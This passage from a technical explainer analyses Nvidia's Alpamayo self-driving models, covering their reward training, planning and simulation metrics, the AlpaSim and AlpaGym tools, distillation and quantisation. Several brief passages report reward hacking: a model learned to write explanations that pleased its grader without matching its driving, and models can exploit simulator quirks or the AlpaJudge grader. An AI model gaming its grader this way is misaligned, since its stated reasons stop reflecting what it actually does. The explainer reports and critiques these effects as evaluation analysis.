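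| With reasoning and consistency rewards | 1.92 m | 4.5 | 0.85 | 6.2% |
| With safety reward as well | 1.94 m | 4.4 | 0.83 | 3.7% |

Nvidia's two headline figures come from the third row. Reasoning quality rose by 45%, from 3.1 to 4.5, and consistency by 37%, from 0.62 to 0.85. The version with the safety reward scored slightly lower on both but reduced close encounters by almost half, which seems a good tradeoff for a car.

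In the second row, rewarding only good explanations improved the explanations but made them agree less with the driving. The model learned to produce text that the grader scored highly, but its paths didn't change to match. Anyone who fine-tunes an Alpamayo model to give clearer reasons without also checking the paths could get the same result.

Some of the gains also come from optimising for the evaluation, since the researchers measured reasoning and consistency with the same kinds of grader that had supplied the rewards. The consistency score measures only whether the text matches the car's manoeuvre, not whether the stated cause was the real one. If the model gives a pedestrian as its reason for braking and the path includes braking, it gets full marks even if the action expert was responding to the car in front. A score of 0.85 therefore means that the text described the manoeuvre correctly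 in roughly 85% of cases.

Nvidia released the weights of Alpamayo 1 without this stage, so outside users could still find the contradictions. In *Reasoning-Trajectory Misalignment*, a user called dedarrow reported cases where the explanation described the car moving left around a parked vehicle but the path curved right.

### Planning accuracy with and without reasoning

Nvidia measures planning accuracy mainly with minADE_6, the minimum average displacement error over six attempts. The model produces six paths for a recorded scene. If $p_i^{(k)}$ is the position at step $i$ on path $k$, $p_i^{*}$ is where the human actually was, and $T$ is the number of steps, then:

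$$\text{minADE}_6 = \min_{k=1,\dots,6}\ \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\left\lVert p_i^{(k)} - p_i^{*}\right\rVert$$

The score counts only the path closest to the human driver's out of the six. This is fair when several paths would be reasonable, because the model isn't penalised for including a lane change that the human didn't make. But it is also generous, because a car has to choose one path without knowing which is best. For a small model fine-tuned on the causal labels, the best of the six paths was on average less than a metre from the human's, while the most likely path was about two metres away.

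The 12% improvement in the first paper comes from difficult scenes in which the model also received the planned route. In those scenes, a small model trained only to produce paths had an error of 0.994 metres over six seconds, compared with 0.868 metres when the same model was trained with causal explanations. The improvement on ordinary test scenes was just under 5%.

Cao and colleagues also trained a version that named its manoeuvres, such as "gentle decelerate" or "steer left", without giving causes. Its error on the difficult scenes was 0.928 metres, so naming the manoeuvre accounted for about half of the improvement and explaining it accounted for the rest. In a larger model, with 3 billion parameters, naming the manoeuvre accounted for more than two-thirds of the improvement. Giving causes does seem to help, but less than the headline result suggests.

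These numbers are also for a much smaller model than the one Nvidia released. Nvidia repeats them in its catalogue entry for Alpamayo 1.5, followed by what looks like an internal note to update the figure for the 10-billion-parameter model and a "Reminder not to publish" (Nvidia).

### Close encounters and the road test

The newsletter article *Training Cars to Reason* reports that the 35% drop in close encounters in the paper's latest version was from 17% without reasoning to 11% with it. The test used 75 scenes of 20 seconds each, chosen for dense traffic, so the difference is four or five scenes.

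In the first version of the paper, Cao and colleagues gave the same two percentages as the rates of leaving the road, and put close encounters at 4% and 3%. They had probably swapped the two columns, because the other scores in that version make sense only with the labels used in the later version. The model without reasoning drove 0.38 kilometres between incidents, or 0.86 excluding encounters from behind. The distance could not have more than doubled if most incidents had involved leaving the road.

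The improvement is less impressive when encounters from behind are left out. The model then drove 0.87 kilometres between incidents with reasoning and 0.86 without it. Most of the gain seems to come from fewer cases in which another vehicle came too close from behind. The other vehicles in this test followed their recorded paths and could not brake to avoid the car, so any model that drove more slowly than the original human risked such an encounter. Reasoning may mainly have kept the car's timing closer to the human's, which is useful but does not show that it prevents a third of the dangerous situations a driver might cause. The margins of error are also wide, and the researchers excluded incidents in which the car had strayed more than four metres from the recorded path.

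Nvidia also drove a test car with the model in city traffic, without human intervention. The researchers don't report how far it drove, so the test shows that the model can control a real car but not how often it would fail. They measured a response time of 99 milliseconds, just within the 100-millisecond limit they consider necessary. Generating a 40-token explanation took about 70 of those milliseconds, and a version without explanations responded in 29. Nvidia later reduced the time spent on explanations in Alpamayo 2 Edge.

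The timing test used an RTX 6000 Pro Blackwell, a workstation graphics card, rather than the DRIVE AGX Thor computer that Nvidia sells for cars. The model was probably smaller than Alpamayo 1, because the test took less than 2 milliseconds per token. With a backbone of 8 billion parameters at the usual precision, this card would need about 9 milliseconds per token, since it has to read nearly all of the parameters from memory each time.

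### What changed in Alpamayo 1.5 and 2 Super

The table compares the three teacher models using figures from Nvidia's fact page. Lower is better for minADE_6, which is measured over 6.4 seconds here, and higher is better for the two scores below it.

| | Alpamayo 1 | Alpamayo 1.5 | Alpamayo 2 Super |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backbone and action expert | 8 + 2 billion | 8 + 2 billion | 32 + 2.3 billion |
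| Cameras | 4 | 4 by default, adjustable | Up to 7, all round the car |
| Text input | Commands | Also navigation and questions | Also navigation and questions |
| Outputs besides path and reasons | None | Answers | Answers, object locations, meta-actions, training labels |
| minADE_6 on difficult scenes | 1.22 m | 0.916 m | 0.911 m |
| LingoQA | Not listed | 74.2 | 79.2 |
| Reasoning in unfamiliar scenes | Not listed | 0.414 | 0.433 |

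The original figure of 32 billion parameters for Alpamayo 2 Super (Nvidia, 2026) counted the backbone but not the action expert. Nvidia had always counted both parts for the earlier models, so its description of the new model as three times as large compares a backbone with complete models. The new backbone is four times as large as the earlier ones.

Alpamayo 1.5 has a newer backbone, was trained with reinforcement learning before release, and can follow navigation text such as an instruction to turn left. A developer can therefore run the same scene with different instructions and compare the paths. Alpamayo 2 Super extends the view to the rear, which matters when a car changes lanes or merges.

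Alpamayo 2 Super can also output meta-actions, which are short names for decisions such as yield, stop or change lanes. A conventional planning program can use these more easily than a paragraph of text, and an engineer can search a large archive for every clip where the model output "yield". Nvidia compared predicted meta-actions with the correct ones on 94,000 internal clips. The score, which is the overlap between the two divided by everything that either included, was about 75% for steering, 74% for lane decisions and 62% for speed. Speed may be harder to predict because slowing gently often differs little from holding speed.

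Developers can ask the model about a scene in ordinary language, and it can draw boxes in the images around the objects its answer refers to. The boxes make answers easier to check, since a reviewer can see which cyclist the answer refers to. They matched the correct boxes with an overlap of 0.71, against 0.17 for Qwen3-VL 32B, a general model of about the same size. However, Nvidia's sample code generates each answer in a separate run from the path. If a developer asks why the car should slow down, the model processes the images again, so its answer isn't a record of the computation that produced the path.

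The minADE_6 results show little benefit from size. Alpamayo 1.5 reduced the error by a quarter with the same number of parameters as its predecessor. Alpamayo 2 Super has more than three times as many parameters but reduced the error by only another 5 millimetres, on a test of 1,434 scenes. The earlier research found a larger effect, with 11% less error when the backbone grew from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, so the benefit of size may be levelling off. The measure may also have become too coarse, because a human's path is only one of many good ones and no model can match it exactly. 2 Super scored somewhat higher than 1.5 in closed-loop simulation, but the difference was within the margin of error.

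### Question answering and the claim to rank first

LingoQA is a public test in which a model answers questions about driving videos and a second model judges the answers. The increase from 74.2 to 79.2 is the clearest gain from the larger backbone. Alpamayo 2 Super ranked first among the 37 models Nvidia evaluated, ahead of Qwen3-VL 32B at 72.2, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at 64.1 and OpenAI's GPT-4o at 56.0. The Google and OpenAI models were old by August 2026, so any lead over current general models is probably smaller.

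The other reasoning test uses scenes unlike those in the training data, so it is closer to Alpamayo's purpose of handling situations that nobody recorded. Alpamayo 2 Super scored 0.433 on this test, only slightly higher than Alpamayo 1.5 and lower than the 0.502 that Nvidia itself reported for GPT-5.5, a general model from OpenAI.

Nvidia claims on its fact page that Alpamayo 2 Super ranks first across all the driving benchmarks it evaluated. The company lists GPT-5.5's higher score beside that claim and calls both statements accurate. Both can be true only if the ranking excludes general models, in which case the LingoQA comparison with Gemini and GPT-4o should not count towards it either.

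GPT-5.5's lead matters little to a carmaker that needs a model to drive, because OpenAI didn't build it to produce a path from seven cameras. It matters more to a team that wants explanations for its own recordings, which a general model can write. Nvidia's researchers used a general model this way in 2025, when they had GPT-5 label most of the data for training the first Alpamayo model to reason.

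## The simulator, training and labelling tools released with the models

An Alpamayo model that predicts recorded paths well can still drive badly, because on the road it has to continue from wherever its last decision put the car. If it steers one degree too far right at 10 metres per second, the car drifts 17 centimetres every second and is half a metre off course after three. Human drivers mostly stay near the middle of the lane, so the training recordings contain few views from that far off-centre. The model's next decision is therefore likely to be worse, and may take the car to a position even rarer in the recordings.

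The effect can be large even when mistakes are rare. Take a model that makes 200 decisions in 20 seconds, each with a 1-in-1,000 chance of being bad. In an open-loop test, where errors cannot build up, the model makes 0.2 bad decisions on average. In the worst closed-loop case, one bad decision leaves the car in such an unfamiliar position that every later decision is bad too. The average is then:

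$$\sum_{t=1}^{200}\left(1-0.999^{t}\right)\approx 19$$

Real models recover from most small errors, so the true number lies somewhere in between, but an open-loop score doesn't show where. *Model-Based Policy Adaptation for Closed-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) found that three driving models had very similar open-loop accuracy. When one of them controlled the car in simulation, its errors became much larger, especially for predictions further ahead. Replanning more often did not reliably help.

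### How AlpaSim turns a recording into a drive

AlpaSim starts from a recorded drive, which Nvidia's NuRec software rebuilds as a 3D scene. NuRec typically uses 3D Gaussian splatting, according to *OpenLongTail* (2026), a paper on generating rare driving data. This technique represents a street as a very large number of soft, coloured blobs, each with its own position, shape and opacity. The software adjusts the blobs until images rendered from the recorded camera positions match the real video. To colour a pixel, it sorts the blobs along the line of sight from nearest to farthest and blends them:

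$$C=\sum_i c_i\,\alpha_i\prod_{j<i}(1-\alpha_j)$$

Here $c_i$ is the colour of blob $i$ and $\alpha_i$ is its opacity at that pixel. A blob behind one with an opacity of 0.8 can contribute at most a fifth of the colour. The formula works for any camera position, so the renderer can also show the street from a metre further left.

Blobs are good for producing images but not for deciding whether a wheel has left the road. AlpaSim therefore also has a mesh of the ground and a map, which it uses to check for collisions, road departures and progress. A run then repeats the same cycle, usually ten times a second:

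1. The renderer produces an image for each of the car's cameras from its current position.
2. The model receives the images, the car's recent motion and the route, and returns a path.
3. A controller converts the path into steering and acceleration, and a physics program works out where the car will be a moment later.
4. A traffic program moves the other road users.
5. The renderer produces new images from the car's new position.

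When the run ends, an evaluation program scores it. The main components run as separate programs, so a developer can replace one without rewriting the others. Nvidia added a plug-in system for replacing components in March, according to its *Expanding the Alpamayo Open Platform for Developing Reasoning AVs* (2026). It also made NuRec generally available, so companies could test on scenes beyond the 900 or so Nvidia had published by then. The Chinese carmaker Li Auto and Nvidia have since written a guide to neural reconstruction, *Scaling Neural Reconstruction for Closed-Loop Autonomous Vehicle Simulation*.

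### The AlpaSim Score

The AlpaSim Score is the average distance, in kilometres, that a model drives between incidents. An incident is a road departure or a close encounter with another road user, and a run ends at the first incident. A more lenient version, "at fault", leaves out close encounters from behind.

| Model | AlpaSim Score | Scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1 | 0.73 ± 0.01 | 910 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 1.37 ± 0.10 | 913 |
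| Alpamayo 2 Super | 1.50 ± 0.13 | 913 |

The 913 scenes contain about five hours of driving. At an assumed average of 30 kilometres an hour, that is roughly 150 kilometres, so a score of 1.5 would mean about 100 incidents, or one in every nine scenes. This doesn't translate directly into crashes on the road, because many incidents are only near misses.

Of the two newer models, 2 Super has more than three times as many parameters as Alpamayo 1.5, but their ranges overlap, at 1.37 to 1.63 for 2 Super and 1.27 to 1.47 for Alpamayo 1.5. If the margins are independent standard errors, two equally good models would differ by at least this much about 40% of the time. The results are also consistent with a real improvement of 20%, so this test is too imprecise to measure the effect of model size.

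The test may also have left out one of 2 Super's main advantages, its new rear cameras. The sample AlpaSim configuration that Nvidia published for the model uses only four cameras, all facing forward or to the side, and Nvidia may have used the same configuration for the official score.

The apparent near-doubling of the score from Alpamayo 1 (0.73) to 1.5 (1.37) is harder to trust, because Nvidia probably changed the test in between. The 0.73 comes from *Alpamayo R1 10B*, Nvidia's documentation for the first model. In May 2026, Nvidia reported 0.81 ± 0.01 on 910 scenes for an unnamed Alpamayo model, most likely 1.5 because 2 Super was not yet out. The 1.37 dates from August and has a margin ten times as wide. Counting only at-fault incidents could explain the difference, as it more than doubled one model's score in Nvidia's 2025 paper. If the unnamed model was 1.5, it improved on Alpamayo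 1 by only about 11% on the older test.

The AlpaSim Score doesn't directly penalise a car for failing to get anywhere. A car that waits safely at a junction for the whole scene adds no distance and no incident. Researchers therefore also use a score for each scene, which depends on progress $p$, the fraction of the recorded route that the car covers. In *GatedVLA with Camera-Based Emergency Braking* (2026), a run scores zero if the car causes a front or side collision, leaves the road or strays more than four metres from the recorded path. Otherwise it earns:

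$$\min\left(\frac{p}{0.8},\,1\right)$$

A car that safely covers 60% of the route scores 0.75, and one that never moves scores nothing.

### AlpaGym

AlpaGym trains models in the simulator. The reinforcement learning Nvidia described for its first model rewarded single predictions on recorded scenes. AlpaGym scores a whole drive, so a model can lose points for a crash that began with a small steering error ten seconds earlier.

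According to the *AlpaGym* documentation in Nvidia's code repository, a training run first launches AlpaSim and sends the model through a set of scenes. The software scores the completed drives, updates the model's weights and passes the new weights to the copies that are still driving. On larger systems, driving and training happen at the same time, so some drives come from slightly outdated weights. In its tutorial, Nvidia recommends monitoring how far these weights lag behind the latest ones.

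The developer has to decide what counts as good driving. Nvidia suggests starting by giving up to 1 point for progress and deducting 10 points for any collision, 5 for leaving the road, and a very small amount for distance from the human driver's path.

AlpaGym learns from these rewards through group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which, as in the training of the first model, compares several attempts at the same scene. Four attempts might turn out as follows, ignoring the deduction for distance:

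| Drive | Progress | Incident | Reward | Difference from average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | None | 1.0 | +4.0 |
| B | 80% | None | 0.8 | +3.8 |
| C | 60% | Left the road | −4.4 | −1.4 |
| D | 60% | Collision | −9.4 | −6.4 |

The average reward is −3. Training makes the decisions in drives A and B more likely and those in C and D less likely. The usual version of GRPO also divides each difference by the group's standard deviation, here about 4.3, so that scenes with large penalties don't dominate. If all four drives had earned the same reward, every difference would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the scene. Developers therefore need scenes that the current model handles well only some of the time.

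These rewards also favour caution. A car that never moves earns about zero, which would be the best result in a group where every other attempt ended in a crash. Training could therefore produce a model that refuses to enter difficult junctions. Nvidia advises developers to start with the simple reward and add terms for whatever failures appear in the simulation videos.

The collision penalty also applies when another car hits the model's car from behind, so it could punish sensible braking if the other cars only repeated their recorded movements. AlpaGym reduces this problem by using traffic models that react to the car, as Nvidia notes on its fact page.

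As of October 2026, Nvidia listed Alpamayo 1.5 as the only model that AlpaGym supports, though it provides instructions for connecting others. Training Alpamayo 1.5 requires at least two GPUs, and Nvidia tested it on a pair with about 50 gigabytes of memory each. The software and weights require 100 to 150 gigabytes of disk space, and the full set of test scenes another 1.5 terabytes. A university group can probably afford this hardware for experiments, but large training runs require many more GPUs.

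Nvidia also used AlpaGym to train Alpamayo 2 Edge, its small in-vehicle model, and reports that closed-loop driving performance improved by 48.9% over the best version trained without it. If performance refers to distance between incidents, this means about a third fewer incidents per kilometre.

Nvidia compared Alpamayo 2 Edge with an earlier version of the same model, so the number can't be used to compare it with larger Alpamayo models, competitors' models or human drivers. The baseline is otherwise fair, because it was the best alternative Nvidia had. But a model trained and tested in the same kind of simulator can learn to exploit the simulator's quirks, so the gain on real roads is probably smaller.

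### Labelling a company's own recordings

A carmaker that wants to fine-tune a model's reasoning needs written explanations, but recordings from its test cars usually contain only sensor and motion data. Nvidia's auto-labeller adds the explanations without human annotators, in three steps:

1. **Find the manoeuvre.** The software uses the car's recorded path to identify actions such as slowing down or changing lanes.
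2. **Pick the key frame.** It selects the moment in the recording at which the driver's decision needs an explanation.
3. **Write the cause.** A vision-language model examines the video and writes what in the scene led to the decision.

If a test car slowed sharply beside a parked van, for example, the path would show when the braking began. The software would select a frame from around that time, and the vision-language model might write that the car slowed because a pedestrian was stepping out from behind the van.

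To use the tool, a developer needs driving clips with video and an accurate record of the car's motion, converted to the software's format. The last step also requires a vision-language model, which can be a commercial model accessed over the internet or a Qwen model run on the developer's own computers. A company with strict rules about its customers' footage would probably choose the local model, because the commercial one requires sending images to another firm. Nvidia tested the software on its A100 and H100 data-centre GPUs.

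Alpamayo 2 Super can also write these labels. By default, it receives the path the car took after the key frame, so it explains a decision the driver made. If that path is missing, developers can have the model predict a path and explain that instead. This makes more recordings usable, but the label may give a convincing reason for something the car never did. A student model trained on such labels would learn to reproduce the teacher model's behaviour, including its mistakes.

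Nvidia estimates that automatic labelling can reduce months of work to days, which is plausible given how long people take to study each clip. The evidence for the quality of the labels is weaker. In its guide to Alpamayo 2 Super, Nvidia reports a similarity of 0.652 between the model's labels and experts' labels on about 8,000 clips, compared with 0.450 for the general model Qwen3-VL 32B. It gives the same two scores for a separate test of question answering, also with about 8,000 examples. This is more likely to be a copying error than a coincidence, and Nvidia's fact page gives the 0.652 only for question answering. A carmaker should have people check a few hundred labels from its own recordings before training on the rest.

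### When simulated results don't carry over to the road

The quality of NuRec's images depends on how closely the car follows the recorded route. If the driving model takes a different path, the renderer may have to fill in things the original cameras never recorded, such as the far side of a parked van. Basant, Kar, Paschalidou and colleagues measured this effect in *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026), which presents a simulator, since renamed Cosmos-Dreams, that generates video with an AI model instead of rebuilding a recorded scene. They replayed the same drives in NuRec and OmniDreams and compared the results statistically with real video. The two were about equally realistic near the recorded path, but further away NuRec's images became much worse while those from OmniDreams stayed more stable.

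Nvidia's researchers have ignored incidents more than four metres from the recorded path when calculating the AlpaSim Score, because poor images can make a good model fail. This avoids penalising a model unfairly, but it can also leave a bad swerve out of the score. *GatedVLA* instead treats straying that far as a complete failure in its scene score, so the same drive can score zero there without affecting the AlpaSim Score.

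Simulated traffic is another source of error. In the main track of Nvidia's public AlpaSim competition, other road users repeat their recorded movements whatever the car does, according to *Lao Siji* (2026), a paper by one of the competing teams. This probably affected the GatedVLA team's results when it added automatic emergency braking to its model. Braking removed the at-fault collision in 26 of 35 scenes, but in 11 of those another vehicle then hit the car from behind. On a real road, at least some of those drivers would have braked too. A developer who trusted the simulation completely might make the car brake too little.

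The scoring software has also had faults. In October 2026, Nvidia and its partners corrected an error that had wrongly failed cars for straying too far from the recorded path, and they recalculated the competition's results (Nvidia's *AlpaSim E2E Closed Loop Challenge* (2026)). They had earlier fixed scenes in which a car could commit a violation even if it followed the human's path exactly. Nvidia deserves credit for publishing these problems, some of which outside users reported because the simulator is open. But small differences between older results may reflect the scoring faults rather than the driving.

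For many purposes, a simulator only needs to rank models in the right order. Basant and colleagues ran four driving models on 501 scenes and got the same ranking with NuRec and OmniDreams. They call this direct evidence that OmniDreams is a faithful proxy for the real world, but it is weaker than that because they assumed that NuRec matches real driving near the recorded path and did not compare either ranking with results from a real car. Three of the four models were also easy to rank, because they were all Alpamayo 1.5, with four, two and one cameras.

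The closest thing to evidence from real roads is a claim in Nvidia's *Which open-source simulation frameworks are purpose-built for testing self-driving car policies* that adding simulated drives reduces the variance of real-world metrics by up to 83%. A company can only test a car on a limited number of real routes, and it may be lucky or unlucky on them. If it also simulates those routes and many others, it can use the simulated results to correct for some of that luck. With the standard statistical method and plenty of simulation, the reduction in variance depends on the correlation $\rho$ between simulated and real results:

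$$1-\frac{\text{variance with simulation}}{\text{variance without it}}=\rho^2$$

A reduction of 83% would imply a correlation of about 0.91 for the metric that benefited most. That would be a strong result and a good reason to use AlpaSim to find situations where a model performs poorly. It would not show that the simulator predicts the number of incidents accurately, because a simulator that produced exactly twice as many close encounters as the road would still have a perfect correlation. To show that, Nvidia would have to publish incident rates for the same model in AlpaSim and on real streets, which it did not do for its road test of the first Alpamayo model.

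## Turning an open model into one that runs in a vehicle

Alpamayo 2 Super doesn't fit in the memory of DRIVE AGX Thor, the computer Nvidia sells for cars. The model needed up to 72,115 mebibytes (about 75.6 gigabytes) in Nvidia's seven-camera test, while Thor has 64 gigabytes for all the programs in the car to share. Using fewer cameras wouldn't make it fit, because the weights alone take up about 69 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter.

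A model with 2 billion parameters needs only about 4 gigabytes for its weights at the same precision. Alpamayo 2 Edge is slightly larger than its rounded size suggests. The Chinese technology site 雷峰网, in *英伟达博客发声*, puts its backbone at about 2.45 billion parameters and its action expert at about 0.2 billion, or 5.3 gigabytes of weights in total.

Speed is the harder limit. At four bits per parameter, the weights of 2 Super would shrink to about 17 gigabytes and fit easily, but the car's computer would have to read nearly all of the model's backbone from memory for each token it generates. If it read 273 gigabytes a second, as Nvidia's related robot computer, Jetson Thor, does, each token would take about 59 milliseconds. A 40-token explanation would take 2.3 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 33 metres. A carmaker therefore needs a model with fewer parameters, as well as compression.

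According to Nvidia's August fact page, the carmaker fine-tunes a teacher model on its own data, distills it into a student, quantises the student (stores its numbers at lower precision) and compiles it for Thor. Since the release of 2 Edge, a carmaker can also skip the distillation and fine-tune Nvidia's small model directly.

### Fine-tuning the teacher and training the student

Fine-tuning the teacher takes much more memory than running it. A common rule of thumb for full fine-tuning is 16 bytes per parameter. By that rule, 2 Super needs about 550 gigabytes, or at least seven 80-gigabyte GPUs, while 2 Edge needs about 42 gigabytes and might fit on one.

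Nvidia also recommends Alpamayo 1.5 as a teacher. It runs on a 24-gigabyte card and predicts paths almost as accurately as 2 Super, so a small team might lose little by choosing it. A team that wants the teacher to explain lane changes and merges has more reason to use the larger 2 Super, because it has a rear view.

The fine-tuned teacher then processes the carmaker's clips. For output supervision, in which the student learns from the teacher's explanations or paths, the documentation of MaxText, an open-source training library, describes an offline and an online version. Offline, the teacher labels every clip once and the student trains on the stored labels. Online, both models process the same clip at the same time, and the student learns to match the probabilities the teacher gives to each possible next token. A standard loss for this is:

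$$L_{\text{output}}=\sum_{w} p_T(w)\,\log\frac{p_T(w)}{p_S(w)}$$

Here $p_T(w)$ and $p_S(w)$ are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to token $w$. The loss is zero when the two probabilities are equal for every token. Suppose the teacher gives "pedestrian" a probability of 70%, "cyclist" 25% and "cone" 5%. A stored label would contain only "pedestrian", but training on the probabilities also teaches the student that the figure could have been a cyclist and was unlikely to be a cone. The online version takes more computation because the large teacher has to run throughout training, and it is simplest when both models split text into the same tokens.

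The student can learn paths with the flow-matching loss described earlier, using the teacher's accelerations and curvatures in place of the human's. A carmaker that has the human's path should usually train on that instead, since the teacher only imitates human driving. The teacher's paths are more useful in simulated scenes that no human drove.

Feature supervision instead compares the numbers inside the two networks. If $h_T$ is a list of numbers from one layer of the teacher and $h_S$ the list from a chosen layer of the student, the loss is:

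$$L_{\text{feature}}=\lVert W h_S-h_T\rVert^2$$

The student's list is usually shorter, so training also fits a matrix, $W$, that converts it to the teacher's length. Engineers discard $W$ afterwards. This gives the student far more information from each clip, including details of the scene that the teacher's explanation left out. The method requires the teacher's weights, so a carmaker could not use it with a model it could only query over the internet.

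One outside developer, michaelvu1207, has already distilled Alpamayo 1.5 into *SIMFORGE-D1.5*, which is 35% smaller and reserves at most 14.42 gibibytes of GPU memory. The developer reports no loss of reasoning performance in an internal test. The model would fit in Thor's memory, but that doesn't mean it would run fast enough.

A student model doesn't have to produce language. KE:SAI beat Alpamayo 1 and 1.5 with a small network whose weights take up about 0.14 gigabytes. A carmaker could train a network of that size on a teacher's paths. The car would no longer produce written explanations, but the carmaker could still use the teacher to label and review recordings in the data centre.

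### Quantising and compiling

In its simplest form, quantisation divides each number $x$ by a scale $s$, rounds it to a whole number and multiplies by the scale again when the model needs the value:

$$q=\operatorname{round}\!\left(\frac{x}{s}\right),\qquad \hat{x}=s\,q$$

With a scale of 0.02, a weight of 0.137 is stored as 7, which stands for 0.14. Nvidia's chips use small floating-point formats instead of whole numbers, but the tradeoff between size and rounding error is the same. FP8 takes one byte per parameter, half the usual two. NVFP4 takes four bits plus a small amount for the scales.

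Engineers often quantise the intermediate results as well as the weights. To choose the scales, they run sample clips through the model and record how large the numbers get, a step called calibration. If whole numbers go up to 127 and the scale is 0.02, the largest value the model can represent is 2.54. A value of 4 from a snowy night scene would be reduced to 2.54. *Quantizing Alpamayo 1*, an example for Nvidia's optimisation software, calibrates the model on only 16 clips. That may be enough for a demonstration, but a carmaker's clips should cover the weather, lighting and rare events its cars will meet.

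Further training can recover some of the lost accuracy. In quantisation-aware distillation, the student model uses low-precision numbers while it learns from the teacher, so training can compensate for the rounding. Nvidia says this works better in practice than distilling at full precision and quantising afterwards. Nvidia's *Quantization-Aware Distillation for NVFP4 Inference Accuracy Recovery* (2026) also applies the method to four-bit language and vision-language models. The results could differ for a driving model, where a small numerical error may change the car's movement.

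Compilation turns the finished network into a program for one type of chip. Nvidia's compiler, TensorRT, combines operations and selects the fastest available way to run them. *ExecuTorch-TensorRT* (Simpson, 2026) describes the process for robot models written in PyTorch, the most common research framework. Developers can compile these models and then run them from C++ or Python. For 2 Edge, 雷峰网 lists calibration for FP8, export to the exchange format ONNX, and compilation with TensorRT.

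Nvidia also speeds up text generation with DFlash2, a form of speculative decoding in which a small draft model proposes several tokens and the main model checks them all in one pass. The main model keeps the proposals up to the first one it rejects. Each pass reads the weights only once, so a run of accepted proposals saves most of the time the main model would take to generate those tokens one by one.

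After each of these steps, engineers need to run the same clips through the old and new versions and compare the paths. Even if the paths differ by only a centimetre on average, there could be one scene in which the new version no longer stops.

### How Nvidia trained Alpamayo 2 Edge

As late as August, Nvidia still held its January position that Alpamayo models would not run directly in vehicles, and its fact page listed "Alpamayo runs in the vehicle" as an error. In October, *NVIDIA Open Models Advance Europe's Sovereign Intelligence Across Industries* (Briski, 2026) introduced 2 Edge, a student model, and described it as bringing scene understanding and motion planning "directly into autonomous vehicles". Nvidia's earlier position still applies to Alpamayo 1, 1.5 and 2 Super.

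Nvidia distilled 2 Edge at least partly from 2 Super. According to 雷峰网, Nvidia used 2 Super to write Chain-of-Causation labels and trained the smaller model on them by offline distillation. The backbone came from Cosmos 3 Edge, a small general model that Nvidia had built from its Nemotron language models. The driving paths in the training data probably came from human drivers, and closed-loop training in AlpaGym then raised driving performance by 48.9%. 2 Super's labels therefore mainly shaped how 2 Edge explains its driving, and those explanations can inherit 2 Super's mistakes.

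The model receives 22 images from six cameras. The two front cameras each supply five images covering the past two seconds, and the four side and rear cameras each supply three covering the past second. Spacing the images unevenly gives the model a longer history than Alpamayo 1, which used four consecutive frames, without adding many tokens. It also receives 20 recent positions of the car and instructions from the navigation system.

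During the initial training, errors in the path update only the action expert, not the backbone. This keeps training for precise control from weakening the backbone's general abilities. The drawback is that if the backbone misses a cyclist, the resulting path error can't improve its detection of cyclists.

When 2 Edge classifies the driving as routine, it produces a single special token instead of an explanation, and the action expert still generates the path. Nvidia hasn't described a separate program that makes this choice, so the model presumably learned it from examples. The labels mostly cover moments when the car changed what it was doing, such as starting to brake, because explaining every frame of steady driving would make the training data repetitive.

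This could fail in the scenes Nvidia built the reasoning for. The model may miss the one unusual thing about a road, treat the road as routine, and produce no explanation. A carmaker should measure how often the model skips its reasoning in scenes where people think it was needed. An average score for explanation quality could miss these cases if it covered only the explanations the model wrote.

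Over 875 AlpaSim scenes with three runs each, 2 Edge drove about 15.15 kilometres between incidents, counting road departures and incidents that were its fault. That is ten times 2 Super's AlpaSim Score of 1.50. Most of the difference probably comes from how Nvidia counted incidents, since the ordinary AlpaSim Score includes close encounters from behind, or from its October corrections to the scoring. A small student is unlikely to be ten times as safe as its teacher, and the 48.9% gain from AlpaGym would explain only a small part of the difference. The sample is also small, since at an average of 30 km/h the runs would cover about 440 kilometres and contain only 29 incidents.

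The open-loop result is easier to believe. On 1,392 samples, the best of the student's six paths was on average 0.52 metres from the human driver's over five seconds. The teacher, Alpamayo 2 Super, had an error of 0.911 metres over 6.4 seconds on a slightly different set. If errors grow roughly with the square of time, that is about 0.56 metres over five seconds, so the student may predict paths about as well as the teacher.

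### AlpaJudge as scorer and source of rewards

A developer who shrinks a model needs to know whether its explanations have become worse. Nvidia calibrated AlpaJudge, its model for scoring explanations, against human judgments. One version, AlpaJudge-RB, compares an explanation with a reference explanation written by an expert. AlpaJudge-RB doesn't receive the images, so if the expert overlooked a pedestrian, it may mark down an explanation that correctly mentions one.

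AlpaJudge-RF works without a reference. It receives images from the two front cameras, a list of the car's manoeuvres before and after the moment in question, and the explanation. According to 雷峰网, it combines a score for action, $A$, with one for reasoning, $R$:

$$\text{score}=0.6A+0.4R$$

The action score covers whether the explanation matches the manoeuvre and whether the behaviour is safe. The reasoning score covers whether the stated causes are visible in the scene, whether anything important is missing and whether the causes account for the decision. An explanation with full marks for action and none for reasoning would still get 60%, so developers should check the two scores separately. AlpaJudge-RF can't check a claim about a motorcycle approaching from behind, because it receives no rear images. It also uses the car's later manoeuvres, so it can only work on recordings.

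Nvidia uses the scores to choose training examples. A model learns little from clips on which it already scores high, and very low scores may come from wrong labels. In one experiment, selecting clips by score increased the share with middling scores from 27% to 81%. Some of the lowest-scoring clips are correctly labeled but difficult, so people still have to review them before a developer discards them.

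The scores also serve as rewards in reinforcement learning, together with rewards for accurate and comfortable paths. Nvidia compared AlpaJudge with a baseline reward in an experiment on 2 Super:

| Reward | Gain in automatic score | Gain in human rating |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 13.4% | 1.8% |
| AlpaJudge | 10.2% | 11.4% |

Training with the baseline reward greatly raised the model's automatic score, but people saw hardly any improvement. They saw far more improvement with AlpaJudge, even though the automatic score rose less. This is good evidence for calibrating a grader against human judgments, and a carmaker that fine-tunes 2 Edge should repeat the human comparison on its own roads. A model can still learn to exploit AlpaJudge if training continues long enough.

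### From image to path in 160 to 190 milliseconds

On DRIVE AGX Thor, 2 Edge takes 160 to 190 milliseconds to turn camera images into a path. In that time, a car travels 2.2 to 2.6 metres at 50 km/h, or 5.8 to 6.9 metres at 130 km/h. The timing comes from the AI-generated summary of Nvidia's technical post, which carries a warning to verify important information.

The delay, even with the brakes' response time added, is short compared with the second or more that a human driver often needs to start braking for something unexpected. But it is well above the 100 milliseconds that Nvidia's researchers considered the limit for their first model.

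The model's planned path begins where the car was when the cameras took the images. The path has 64 points, a tenth of a second apart, and the car has already passed the first by the time the path is ready. The steering and braking software therefore has to start from the car's current position.

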